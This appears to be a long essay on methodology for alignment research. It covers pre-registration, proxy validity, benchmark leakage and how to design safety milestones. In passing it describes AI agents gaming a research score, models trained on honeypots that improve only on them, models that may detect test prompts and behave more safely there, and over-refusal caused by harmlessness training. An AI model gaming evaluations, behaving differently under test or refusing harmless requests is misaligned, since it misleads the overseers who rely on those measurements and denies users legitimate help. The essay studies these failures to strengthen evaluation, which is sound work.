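*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that agents with shared weights and training data may make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw, all ten miss it about once in ten million cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance that all ten miss it is still 20 percent. Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is safer because they use a benchmark to test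 whether a fix works. This protects against reviewers misjudging the result, but not against choosing the wrong benchmark.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful and proposes having agents test and improve the evaluation methods themselves. These agents would also need a score. They could be scored on whether their tests expose planted flaws, but agents trained this way might only get better at exposing the kinds of flaw that people already know how to plant.

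## Pre-registered success criteria

Even a team that tests only one method can inflate its results by deciding after the experiment what counts as success. Suppose a new training method makes no difference to honesty on average, but the scores rise on one of three models or under one of several grading rules. If the team reports only that comparison, readers will think the method works. Pre-registration guards against this. Researchers record their hypothesis, measure, analysis and success criterion in a time-stamped document before they see any results. Readers can then compare that document with the published paper.

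### Twenty chances to succeed

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example in which the choice of measure decides how well a model seems to predict the sharing of social media posts. The model is close to 100 percent accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts, but so few posts get that many that always answering "no" would also be very accurate. When the task is to predict the number of re-posts, the same model and data explain only about 35 percent of the variance. A researcher who tries both versions can publish the first as a success and drop the second.

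The risk grows quickly with the number of measures. Suppose a method has no effect at all, and a team tests it on 20 independent measures at the 5 percent significance level, so that each has a 5 percent chance of showing a false success. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Real measures overlap, which lowers this figure. The team could also set a stricter level of 0.25 percent for each measure, which brings the overall chance back to about 5 percent. But readers can check for this correction only if they know about all 20 measures.

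Experiments on language models offer far more than 20 choices, and each is easy to try. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one experiment, varying the model, the prompt, the question and other details. The experiment tested for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as evidence that the finding was robust.

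### What to write down

Vaccaro proposes a registration template in which researchers record exact model versions, full prompts, settings, rules for discarding answers, the main outcome and the decision rule. They also record how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot stage and, if another model grades the answers, that model's version and instructions. Hofman and colleagues propose that researchers register the problem, measures and baselines before training any model, then register again before opening the test set.

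Researchers registering an alignment experiment should also name the target, so that readers can judge the proxy against it, and specify which result would count as failure. Here is a made-up example for a method meant to reduce deceptive answers.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Target | The model does not try to make users believe things it has reason to think false |
| Primary measure | Share of 1,000 unused scenarios in which the model has an incentive to mislead and contradicts its own answer to the same question asked neutrally |
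| Grader | One named model version with a fixed prompt |
| Baseline | The same model without the method, but with an instruction to be honest |
| Models | Exact versions of three open models, all of which the team will report |
| Pilot history | Four versions of the method and 15 grader prompts, tried on 200 other scenarios |
| Exclusions | None; the team reruns an unreadable answer once and then counts it as deceptive |
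| Side effect | Share of 1,000 harmless questions that the model refuses |
| Success | On every model, the 95 percent interval for the reduction in deceptive answers lies above 5 percentage points, and refusals rise by no more than 3 points |
| Failure | On any model, that interval lies below 5 points, or refusals rise by more than 3 points |
| Any other result | Inconclusive |

Suppose the baseline model deceives in 30 percent of scenarios. If the method lowers this to 20 percent, the interval for the reduction runs from about 6 to 14 points, which meets the criterion on that model. If the rate falls only to 23 percent, the interval runs from about 3 to 11 points. That result is statistically significant, and without pre-registration the team could call it a success. Under the registered criterion it is inconclusive, because the reduction may be smaller than the 5 points the team had said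 would matter. If the rate doesn't change, the interval runs from −4 to 4 points and the method has failed.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has much more experience with registration than AI research does. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered in a public database before publication.

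In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in almost half the trials, not far from the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin say that this before-and-after comparison cannot show cause. Around 2000, ordinary heart care was also improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to stand out, and the institute became more closely involved in running its trials. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation.

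The outcomes measured also changed. Many early trials measured something intermediate, such as blood pressure or artery width, while most later ones counted illness and death. This change does not seem to explain the drop. In a rough sorting of the listed outcomes, 7 of the 14 early trials that counted illness or death found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

The timing of registration is a more serious weakness. The database opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had started before then, so they must have registered partway through. Their investigators may have fixed the outcomes in earlier protocols, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from registration itself.

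### Registered reports and switched outcomes

Some journals go further and offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

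If a share t of the tested hypotheses is true, the expected share of positive results is

t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05,

where power is the chance that a study detects a true effect. To reach 96 percent honestly, psychologists would have to test almost nothing but true hypotheses and almost never miss an effect. A rate of 44 percent requires only that half the hypotheses are true and that studies detect 83 percent of the true ones.

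Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain the gap. But this comparison is also observational. Researchers chose the format themselves, and they may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure of, since the journal will publish the result either way.

Registration also does little if nobody compares the paper with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. The trial papers correctly reported only 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, even when disclosed changes counted as correct. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing them as new, more than five per trial on average.

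The team sent correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. Two of the journals rejected every letter, although all five endorsed the reporting standard that the papers had not met. In an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite, the studies that examined whether switching favoured significant outcomes found that it did in half the trials, though an undisclosed change does not prove that the investigators were hiding a bad result. Checking one trial took between one and seven hours, and a funder could reasonably spend that long on a milestone that decides a large grant.

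### Registration in AI research

Machine learning researchers already use held-out tests for a similar purpose. Vaccaro points out that experiments on model behaviour often have nothing to hold out, because researchers write the prompts for the study.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on registered reports in 2020 and 2021. The proposal for the first, *The pre-registration experiment*, criticises the field's "heavy reliance upon performance as a proxy for scientific progress". In the format described in the proposal for the second, *The pre-registration workshop*, authors submit a paper without results, and reviewers judge its arguments and experimental design. Hofman and colleagues had machine learning researchers try their pre-registration template on a practice problem. Several might have reported biased estimates without it, though the study had no comparison group.

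*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which examines what language models say about themselves, pre-registered 13 expected outcomes with numerical limits before running the final test once. Nine held, and one effect that had measured 0.22 during development came out at −0.01. Reporting only the development data, or only the successes, would have made the results look stronger than they were.

Departures from the plan are common here too, but some teams list them. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical information that models leave out, has a table comparing the registered analyses with those the team ran. The plan called for a structured evaluation of every response in the main run, but only 245 of 3,600 responses received one. The team also never ran a registered check on that evaluation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discloses that one of its deception experiments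 was not registered, and reports a run that failed its own checks as a failure.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) follows a much stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only". The rule prevents a team from excusing its own changes but also gives the team a reason not to record small ones.

"Pre-registered" can also mean different things. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), it means that the team saved its predictions in its own files, with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint can reveal later edits, but readers have to trust the team about the date, which they would not need to do with a public registry.

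### A null result from a biology laboratory

The most useful safety example is a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading language models.

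The team registered the trial before participants began. It registered the full analysis plan after the trial had started, and possibly after it had ended, but before the analysts knew which group each participant was in. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

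After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In an unregistered study, this could easily have become the main finding. It would have been even more tempting to highlight the cell culture task. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7 percent of those with language models succeeded at it, significantly more than the 62.5 percent of those without (P = 0.025). The difference was not significant among everyone in the trial (P = 0.059).

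Because the primary outcome was null, readers should treat the figure of 1.42 as a hypothesis for another trial. It also measures success on a typical task rather than completion of the whole sequence, and its interval includes no benefit.

A developer also cannot use the null result to reassure the public. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its interval is compatible with language models making completion more than twice as likely. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

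Hong and colleagues disclosed several changes to the plan. Early on, they lowered the accuracy participants needed to move on from the first task and the amount of DNA required in the cloning task. Later they switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers, and they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because the supplies they had provided made the original amount unrealistic. The new virus threshold affected the primary outcome and was set after the trial ended, but before the analysts knew which group each participant was in, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

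### Objections to registration

Some researchers worry that registration would discourage exploration, which has produced many of the field's surprises. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore and publish what they find, as long as they label it as exploratory and confirm it separately. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) does something similar by sorting its decisions into those made before any data, partway through and afterwards. The margin for treating two results as equivalent is in the last group, because the author chose it after seeing the estimate. Early interpretability work, where nobody yet knows what to measure, may have nothing worth registering.

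Models also change quickly, and a developer may withdraw a registered model before the experiment starts. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of safety instructions in groups of AI agents, had to replace some models and documented this in two updates to its registration.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use frequent LLM releases to guard against p-hacking. The researcher registers the whole procedure and a rule for which models qualify, then runs the test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model isn't available at registration, the researcher can't tune the prompt to it. For the models considered in the paper, the median wait would have been about 10 days.

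Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, a model compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should have fewer calories about half the time. A dishonest researcher "succeeded" if a model chose the second day in at least 53 percent of comparisons. Across 20 models and 11 prompts or settings, this happened 44 times, and in 32 of those cases the same setup failed on the next model. When Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment, covering both questions, six of the seven setups that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

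In the published results for the food diaries, a setup that had worked on one model worked on the next 27 percent of the time, compared with a 24 percent pass rate across all usable combinations of model and setup. Choosing a setup because it had worked before therefore gave the dishonest researcher almost no advantage. But a false success rate of about one in four is still very high. It results from the low threshold, since a test at the 5 percent level with 100 diaries would require 59 percent. Registration removes the benefit of choosing after the fact, but false successes can still be common if the registered criterion is loose.

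This protocol suits claims about language models in general. A developer who wants to know whether a fix works on its own model can't find out by waiting for someone else's model, and would have to test the fix on new scenarios instead.

Another objection is that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because a researcher can run it many times and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro answers that low costs make registration more necessary, and that the researcher would have to disclose those earlier runs or lie when answering the template's question about pilot work.

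As with the AI agents' searches, new test data make it less likely that earlier runs will lead to a false pass. If a team tries 20 useless methods and registers one that happened to pass, that method will pass again on the same scenarios if randomness is switched off, but it has only the usual 5 percent chance of passing on new ones.

Machine learning researchers often publish their code, which lets others repeat the reported experiment but does not reveal the versions the team tried and abandoned. Some still consider publishing code a sufficient safeguard.

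### A registered bad proxy is still a bad proxy

Registration stops a team from changing its measure, but it does not improve a measure with poor construct validity. For example, SANDS, one of the two successful later trials in the review by Kaplan and Irvin, treated people with diabetes and used the thickness of an artery wall in the neck as its primary outcome. The treatment improved this measure significantly, but it did not reduce deaths or cardiovascular events such as heart attacks and strokes, and the treated group had more adverse events. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference in rare events, but its success on the registered measure was still no evidence that patients were better off.

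The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, though older and unregistered, used a better measure. It tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, so counting those heartbeats could have made the drugs look successful. The investigators instead counted cardiac deaths and arrests, and found that the drugs did harm.

The hypothetical registration for deceptive answers has a similar weakness. Its measure detects a lie only when the model contradicts its neutral answer, so a model that gave the same false answer both times would score perfectly. A training method could produce that consistency without making the model more honest. To catch this, the team would have to register a second measure that does not depend on the model's account, such as questions about files the team knows the model has read.

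## What the cases share and how to design a milestone

In each case, researchers had a number that was less reliable evidence of progress than it seemed. The table sorts the cases by how the link between proxy and target failed.

| Proxy | Target | Kind of failure | What exposed the gap | What replaced or joined the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on written safety tests | Safety beyond what capability brings | Often never valid | Correlation with capability | Reported correlations; calibration error instead of the Brier score |
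| SAE quality scores | Finding the concepts a model uses | Never valid, or too noisy | Partly random SAEs; artificial data | More datasets; practical tasks |
| SAE reconstruction at a given sparsity | Usefulness | Never valid or broken by selection; nobody knows which | Newer designs barely improved at probing | Comparison with ordinary probes |
| A tool's score without an auditor | Helping an auditor find a hidden flaw | Never valid | Audits with and without the tool | The auditor's success rate |
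| Harmlessness score | Preventing harm while staying useful | Broken by selection, in training | Refusals of safe questions | Paired refusal rates; graded answers |
| Accuracy on hazardous questions after unlearning | Removing knowledge | Broken by selection | Retraining that brought facts back | Accuracy after a recovery attempt |
| Misbehaviour in honeypots | Behaviour in real use | Broken by training on similar scenarios; perhaps gamed | Held-out audits; suppressed recognition | Broader audits; tests built from incidents |
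| AI agents' weak-to-strong score | Methods that also work elsewhere | Gamed | Agents' logs; new tasks | Hidden tests; several benchmarks |
| Whichever outcome came out well | Whether a treatment works | Broken by selection, after the results | Comparison with the registered plan | An outcome fixed in advance |

The honeypot case has the clearest evidence that optimisation damaged the measure. Anthropic compared models with and without the training, and the trained models did better on the honeypots but no better on held-out audits. The unlearning evidence is nearly as good, since researchers could still recover most of the facts after the score had fallen. Early chat assistants likewise learned to refuse because refusing scored well.

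In all three cases, a training algorithm changed the model to improve the proxy. Where researchers instead built on whichever method scored best, the evidence mostly shows that the measures were weak to begin with. Selection may also have made the SAE scores less reliable, but no study has tested for that.

A team can identify a weak measure before the project starts, often in a few days, by trying it on something that should fail. Damage from optimising for the measure appears only later, so the team has to check the measure again after improving the score.

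A weak measure can still be good enough for coarse comparisons. Chanin ranked SAEs by each of the less noisy metrics and checked how well the rankings agreed. For four SAEs with very different designs, the average correlation between rankings was 0.44. For four similar ones it was 0.08, so the choice of metric practically determined which SAE ranked first.

### Does heavy reuse ruin a public test?

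The best-known evidence that a test can remain useful after years of being used to select models comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years testing image classifiers on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and many had tuned their classifiers on the test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

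They considered three causes for the drop: overfitting to the old test images, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain only about one point. To separate the other two causes, they compared many classifiers. Later classifiers were the product of more tuning, so overfitting should have cost them more. Instead, the ImageNet results followed the line

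new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent. Each point gained on the old test was therefore worth slightly more than a point on the new one. AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, while the top model fell from 82.9 to 72.2. The order of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. Their comparison is better at ruling out overfitting that grew over time than overfitting that affected all the classifiers equally, but an equal effect would not change the ranking either.

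*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) avoided the problem of differing difficulty by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, where contestants submit predictions for a shared dataset. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. The most popular competition scored by accuracy received 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores remained almost equal. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap was typically less than one point.

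Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't random, and three had public or private test sets of only 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Most alignment tests are much smaller than these Kaggle test sets, so luck can inflate the best score more. Suppose 35,000 submissions all have a true accuracy of 70 percent and make independent errors. On the 249,344 public examples in the most popular Kaggle competition, the best would score about 0.4 points too high. On TruthfulQA's 817 questions, it would score nearly 7 points too high. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that real submissions make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. Kaggle contestants also couldn't see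 the test answers, whereas a language model may have read the answers to an alignment test.

### Language models and leaked tests

Studies of language models suggest that leaked questions are a bigger problem than repeated selection. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some base models can reproduce complete questions and reference answers from public benchmarks. When the researchers gave no credit for these items, some scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed. Alignment researchers often start from public base models, so leaked questions can affect a team's results even if the team never trained on the test.

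*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates deliberate cheating with small models trained on public test items from HELM Lite, a suite of ten tasks. One scored 93.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 80.9 percent for the best model on the leaderboard. The small model ranked first on nine of the ten tasks and scored zero on the tenth, a set of legal questions.

The evidence on safety tests is thinner. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wrote new questions to match one category of TruthfulQA. Neither people nor a trained classifier could reliably tell the new questions from the old, and models that predated TruthfulQA found both sets about equally hard. Some of the 20 newer models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones, and GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher. Haimes and colleagues conclude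 that developers will game tests without oversight, but test questions can also leak into training data by accident. The difficulty check used only weak models, so it cannot show that the two sets are equally hard for GPT-4.

Selection without leaks seems to have smaller effects. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), automatic tuners searched for better prompts for eleven open models. On the questions used to pick it, the best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference, on average. Part of this gap exists because the reference averages over several good prompts instead of using only the best. But a few points can still change a decision. In one group of 44 comparisons, the best prompt's score and the reference led to the same conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt only 21 times.

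Companies can also select their best results in private. Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues included among their alignment benchmarks, ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could choose which scores to publish. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

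*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording benchmark questions largely preserved the ranking of language models. Rankings on different benchmarks agree much less. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52. When they trained every model on the same practice material for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how well developers had prepared each model for each kind of task, which they can do without seeing any test questions.

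### Eight design rules

The easiest safeguard against a measure that was never valid is to test it on an uninformative baseline, something that cannot have the target property, such as a program that refuses every request or an SAE with random weights. Such baselines did surprisingly well on R-Judge and in SAE probing. The check usually takes little more than one extra run. If the baseline scores poorly, this shows only that the measure responds to something the baseline lacks, which may not be the target property.

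A strong simple baseline stops a team from claiming credit for a complicated method when an easy one works as well. Ordinary probes and prompting provided this check on SAEs. But a team has little reason to tune the baseline carefully. SAE probes, for example, looked useful partly because the first baselines were weak. It helps to give both methods the same tuning budget, or to let a sceptic build the baseline.

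Controlling for general capability prevents a team from meeting a milestone by waiting for a better model. Ren and colleagues point to the slope as well as the correlation, since a benchmark is most useful for safetywashing when its scores rise both reliably and steeply with capability. A single project can apply the control by testing the same base model with and without the new method. The drawback is that this control excludes safety gains that come with capability, even though users benefit from them.

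A paired metric blocks gains on one measure that come at the expense of another, as when a model gives fewer harmful answers because it refuses more requests. A check of this kind cut the progress that AI agents could claim by more than half. Pairing doubles the testing, and someone has to decide how much of one measure to give up for the other. It also covers only the side effect that the team thought of.

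Held-out tests guard against luck and training on the test. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a validation set, a test set of 500 questions and a reserve of 672 that will replace the test set if it leaks. A model that does much better on the validation set than on the test set has probably seen the validation questions. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), writing a new set to match a public test gives the strongest control over leaks but is expensive, and newly collected tasks are an alternative. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) updates its test using recent scientific papers.

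Test questions can't stay completely secret, because a tester has to send them to the model. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test with private questions, sends them to some companies under those companies' standard terms. Replacing the questions also makes scores hard to compare over time. On ImageNet, slightly harder images lowered classifiers' scores by more than ten points, so a team that replaces its questions should run the old model on the new ones too.

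Testing a method on a practical task, with success defined independently of the method, shows when its proxy score has improved without the method becoming more useful. Detecting harmful requests showed this for SAEs, and full audits showed it for auditing tools. Such tasks are slow and expensive, and a failure may be due to the user rather than the tool. They are also proxies, so a team can over-optimise for them.

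Fixing the criterion in advance prevents a team from choosing its measure after seeing the results, but it can also commit the team to a bad measure. The best evidence for this rule comes from the observational comparisons in medicine and psychology.

For that reason, a milestone also needs a set date or event for reviewing or dropping the proxy. Age alone is a poor trigger. In an analysis that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 54.5 percent of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, but so were 42.9 percent of those less than two years old. A specific event, such as a leak or a simple baseline passing the test, is a better trigger. Haimes and colleagues propose withholding part of every dataset, regularly comparing scores on the public and private parts, and retiring the benchmark when necessary. Of the eight rules, this one has the weakest evidence, since nobody has compared projects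 with and without such reviews. Dropping a measure also breaks the record of past scores. It gives a team an excuse to abandon a test it is failing, too, so the team should set the trigger in advance.

### Revising a milestone step by step

Suppose a company gives its safety team the milestone "harmful answers below 1% within 18 months". The company's current model gives a harmful answer to 4% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones.

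The team may have passed already, because the milestone's 1 percent could mean 1 percent of all answers. If one request in 100 is harmful, only 0.04 percent of all answers are harmful. The company therefore revises the milestone to count harmful answers as a share of harmful requests.

The team can now pass by making the model refuse almost everything. A second limit prevents this by allowing the model to refuse no more than 6 percent of harmless requests. These requests have to include questions that only sound dangerous. Otherwise, the model could meet the limit by answering questions about recipes and holiday plans while still refusing most questions about chemistry.

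The next weakness is the test set. If the team writes its own 500 harmful requests, it can pick easy ones, train on them, or keep testing new versions until one passes by chance. A version with a true rate of 1.5 percent has about a 13 percent chance of giving four or fewer harmful answers, which is below the limit. If the team tested ten such versions and their results were independent, there would be about a 76 percent chance that at least one passed.

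So the company has an outside tester write 3,000 new requests and run one version of the model on them once. The model passes if it gives no more than 20 harmful answers. If its true rate of harmful answers were 1 percent, it would pass only about 3.5 percent of the time. At 1.5 percent it would almost never pass, and at 0.5 percent it would pass about 92 percent of the time. These figures assume that the requests are largely independent. They would not be if the tester made them by rewording 30 originals, which is the same problem as with the brain recordings from seven people.

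Even if a model passes without gaming the test, the team's work might not be the reason, because the company may have switched to a better base model. The tester therefore also runs the test on the same base model with the company's previous safety training and an instruction to refuse harmful requests. If this baseline passes too, the company has a safer product but no evidence that the project made it safer.

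The team could also narrow the definition of harm or find a lenient grader, so the company sets the definition and chooses the grader at the start. An average can hide a few very serious failures, so 600 of the 3,000 requests concern weapons that could kill many people, and none of these may get a harmful answer.

Fixed requests still don't imitate a determined attacker well, so the company adds a practical task. Two similar groups of outside testers each get 200 hours to attempt the same 40 harmful projects, such as planning a fraud. One group uses the current model and the other uses the new one. In an earlier trial, testers completed about 20 projects with the current model, so the company sets a target of at least 10 fewer with the new model.

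The revised milestone reads:

- Within 18 months, an outside tester runs one named version of the model on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests that the team has never seen.
- At most 20 harmful requests get a harmful answer, including none of the 600 about weapons, and the model refuses at most 180 harmless requests.
- The baseline gives at least 20 more harmful answers than the new model.
- Attackers complete at least 10 fewer of the 40 projects with the new model than with the current one.
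- The definition of harm, the grader and the baseline stay as they were at the start. A team that fails may try once more, on a reserve set.
- The tester reviews the measure after nine months, or earlier if the requests leak, the baseline passes in a trial, or users cause a kind of harm that the test leaves out. The company publishes the results on the old measure along with any new one.

An unsafe model could still pass this milestone in several ways. If the grader overlooks half of the harmful answers, a model that gives harmful answers 1.5 percent of the time meets the limit of 20 about a third of the time. A model may also detect the test requests and answer them more safely than real ones. An attacker with more than 200 hours may succeed, or may split a project into questions that are harmless on their own. Allowing a second attempt roughly doubles the chance of passing by luck. The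 conditions also don't cover harm that the model does without being asked, which would need a separate milestone.

### The case against heavier milestones

The revised milestone takes a lot of work to test. If a person needs three minutes to grade each answer, grading the 12,000 answers from the new model and the baseline takes 600 hours. The attackers need another 400 hours, so a single attempt takes about six months of one person's work, not counting the time to write the requests. Haimes and colleagues also say their matched test took a large amount of experts' time, although it covered only one category of one benchmark.

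A company deciding whether to release a model has the resources for this. Two researchers with a three-month grant don't, but they could still run an uninformative baseline and a simple rival method, report a side effect, and keep some questions for a single final test. The more demanding checks make sense when a release or a large grant depends on the result.

Strict rules also slow learning. If a team can use its real test only twice, it has to find its mistakes on other data, which may be worse. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes machine learning more reliable. Their evidence from Kaggle contests supports relaxed rules for large, random test sets with hidden answers. It is weaker for ordinary benchmarks, because Kaggle contestants knew that a private score would decide the winner and so had good reason not to overfit to the public one.

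The most serious drawback of demanding milestones may be that problems that are hard to measure get neglected. A project to reduce harmful answers can meet all eight rules, but a project on deception by systems that don't exist yet has no valid test set and may not even have a simple baseline. If funders require demanding milestones from everyone, they will tend to fund the first project even when they think the second matters more.

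Funders can set aside part of their budget for work without a numerical milestone and judge it by its arguments, its predictions and what other researchers do with it. Favouritism and fashion can influence these judgements, and a confident writer may do well for years without producing anything true. But inventing a score for a project doesn't remove these weaknesses, and it may make funders slower to notice them.
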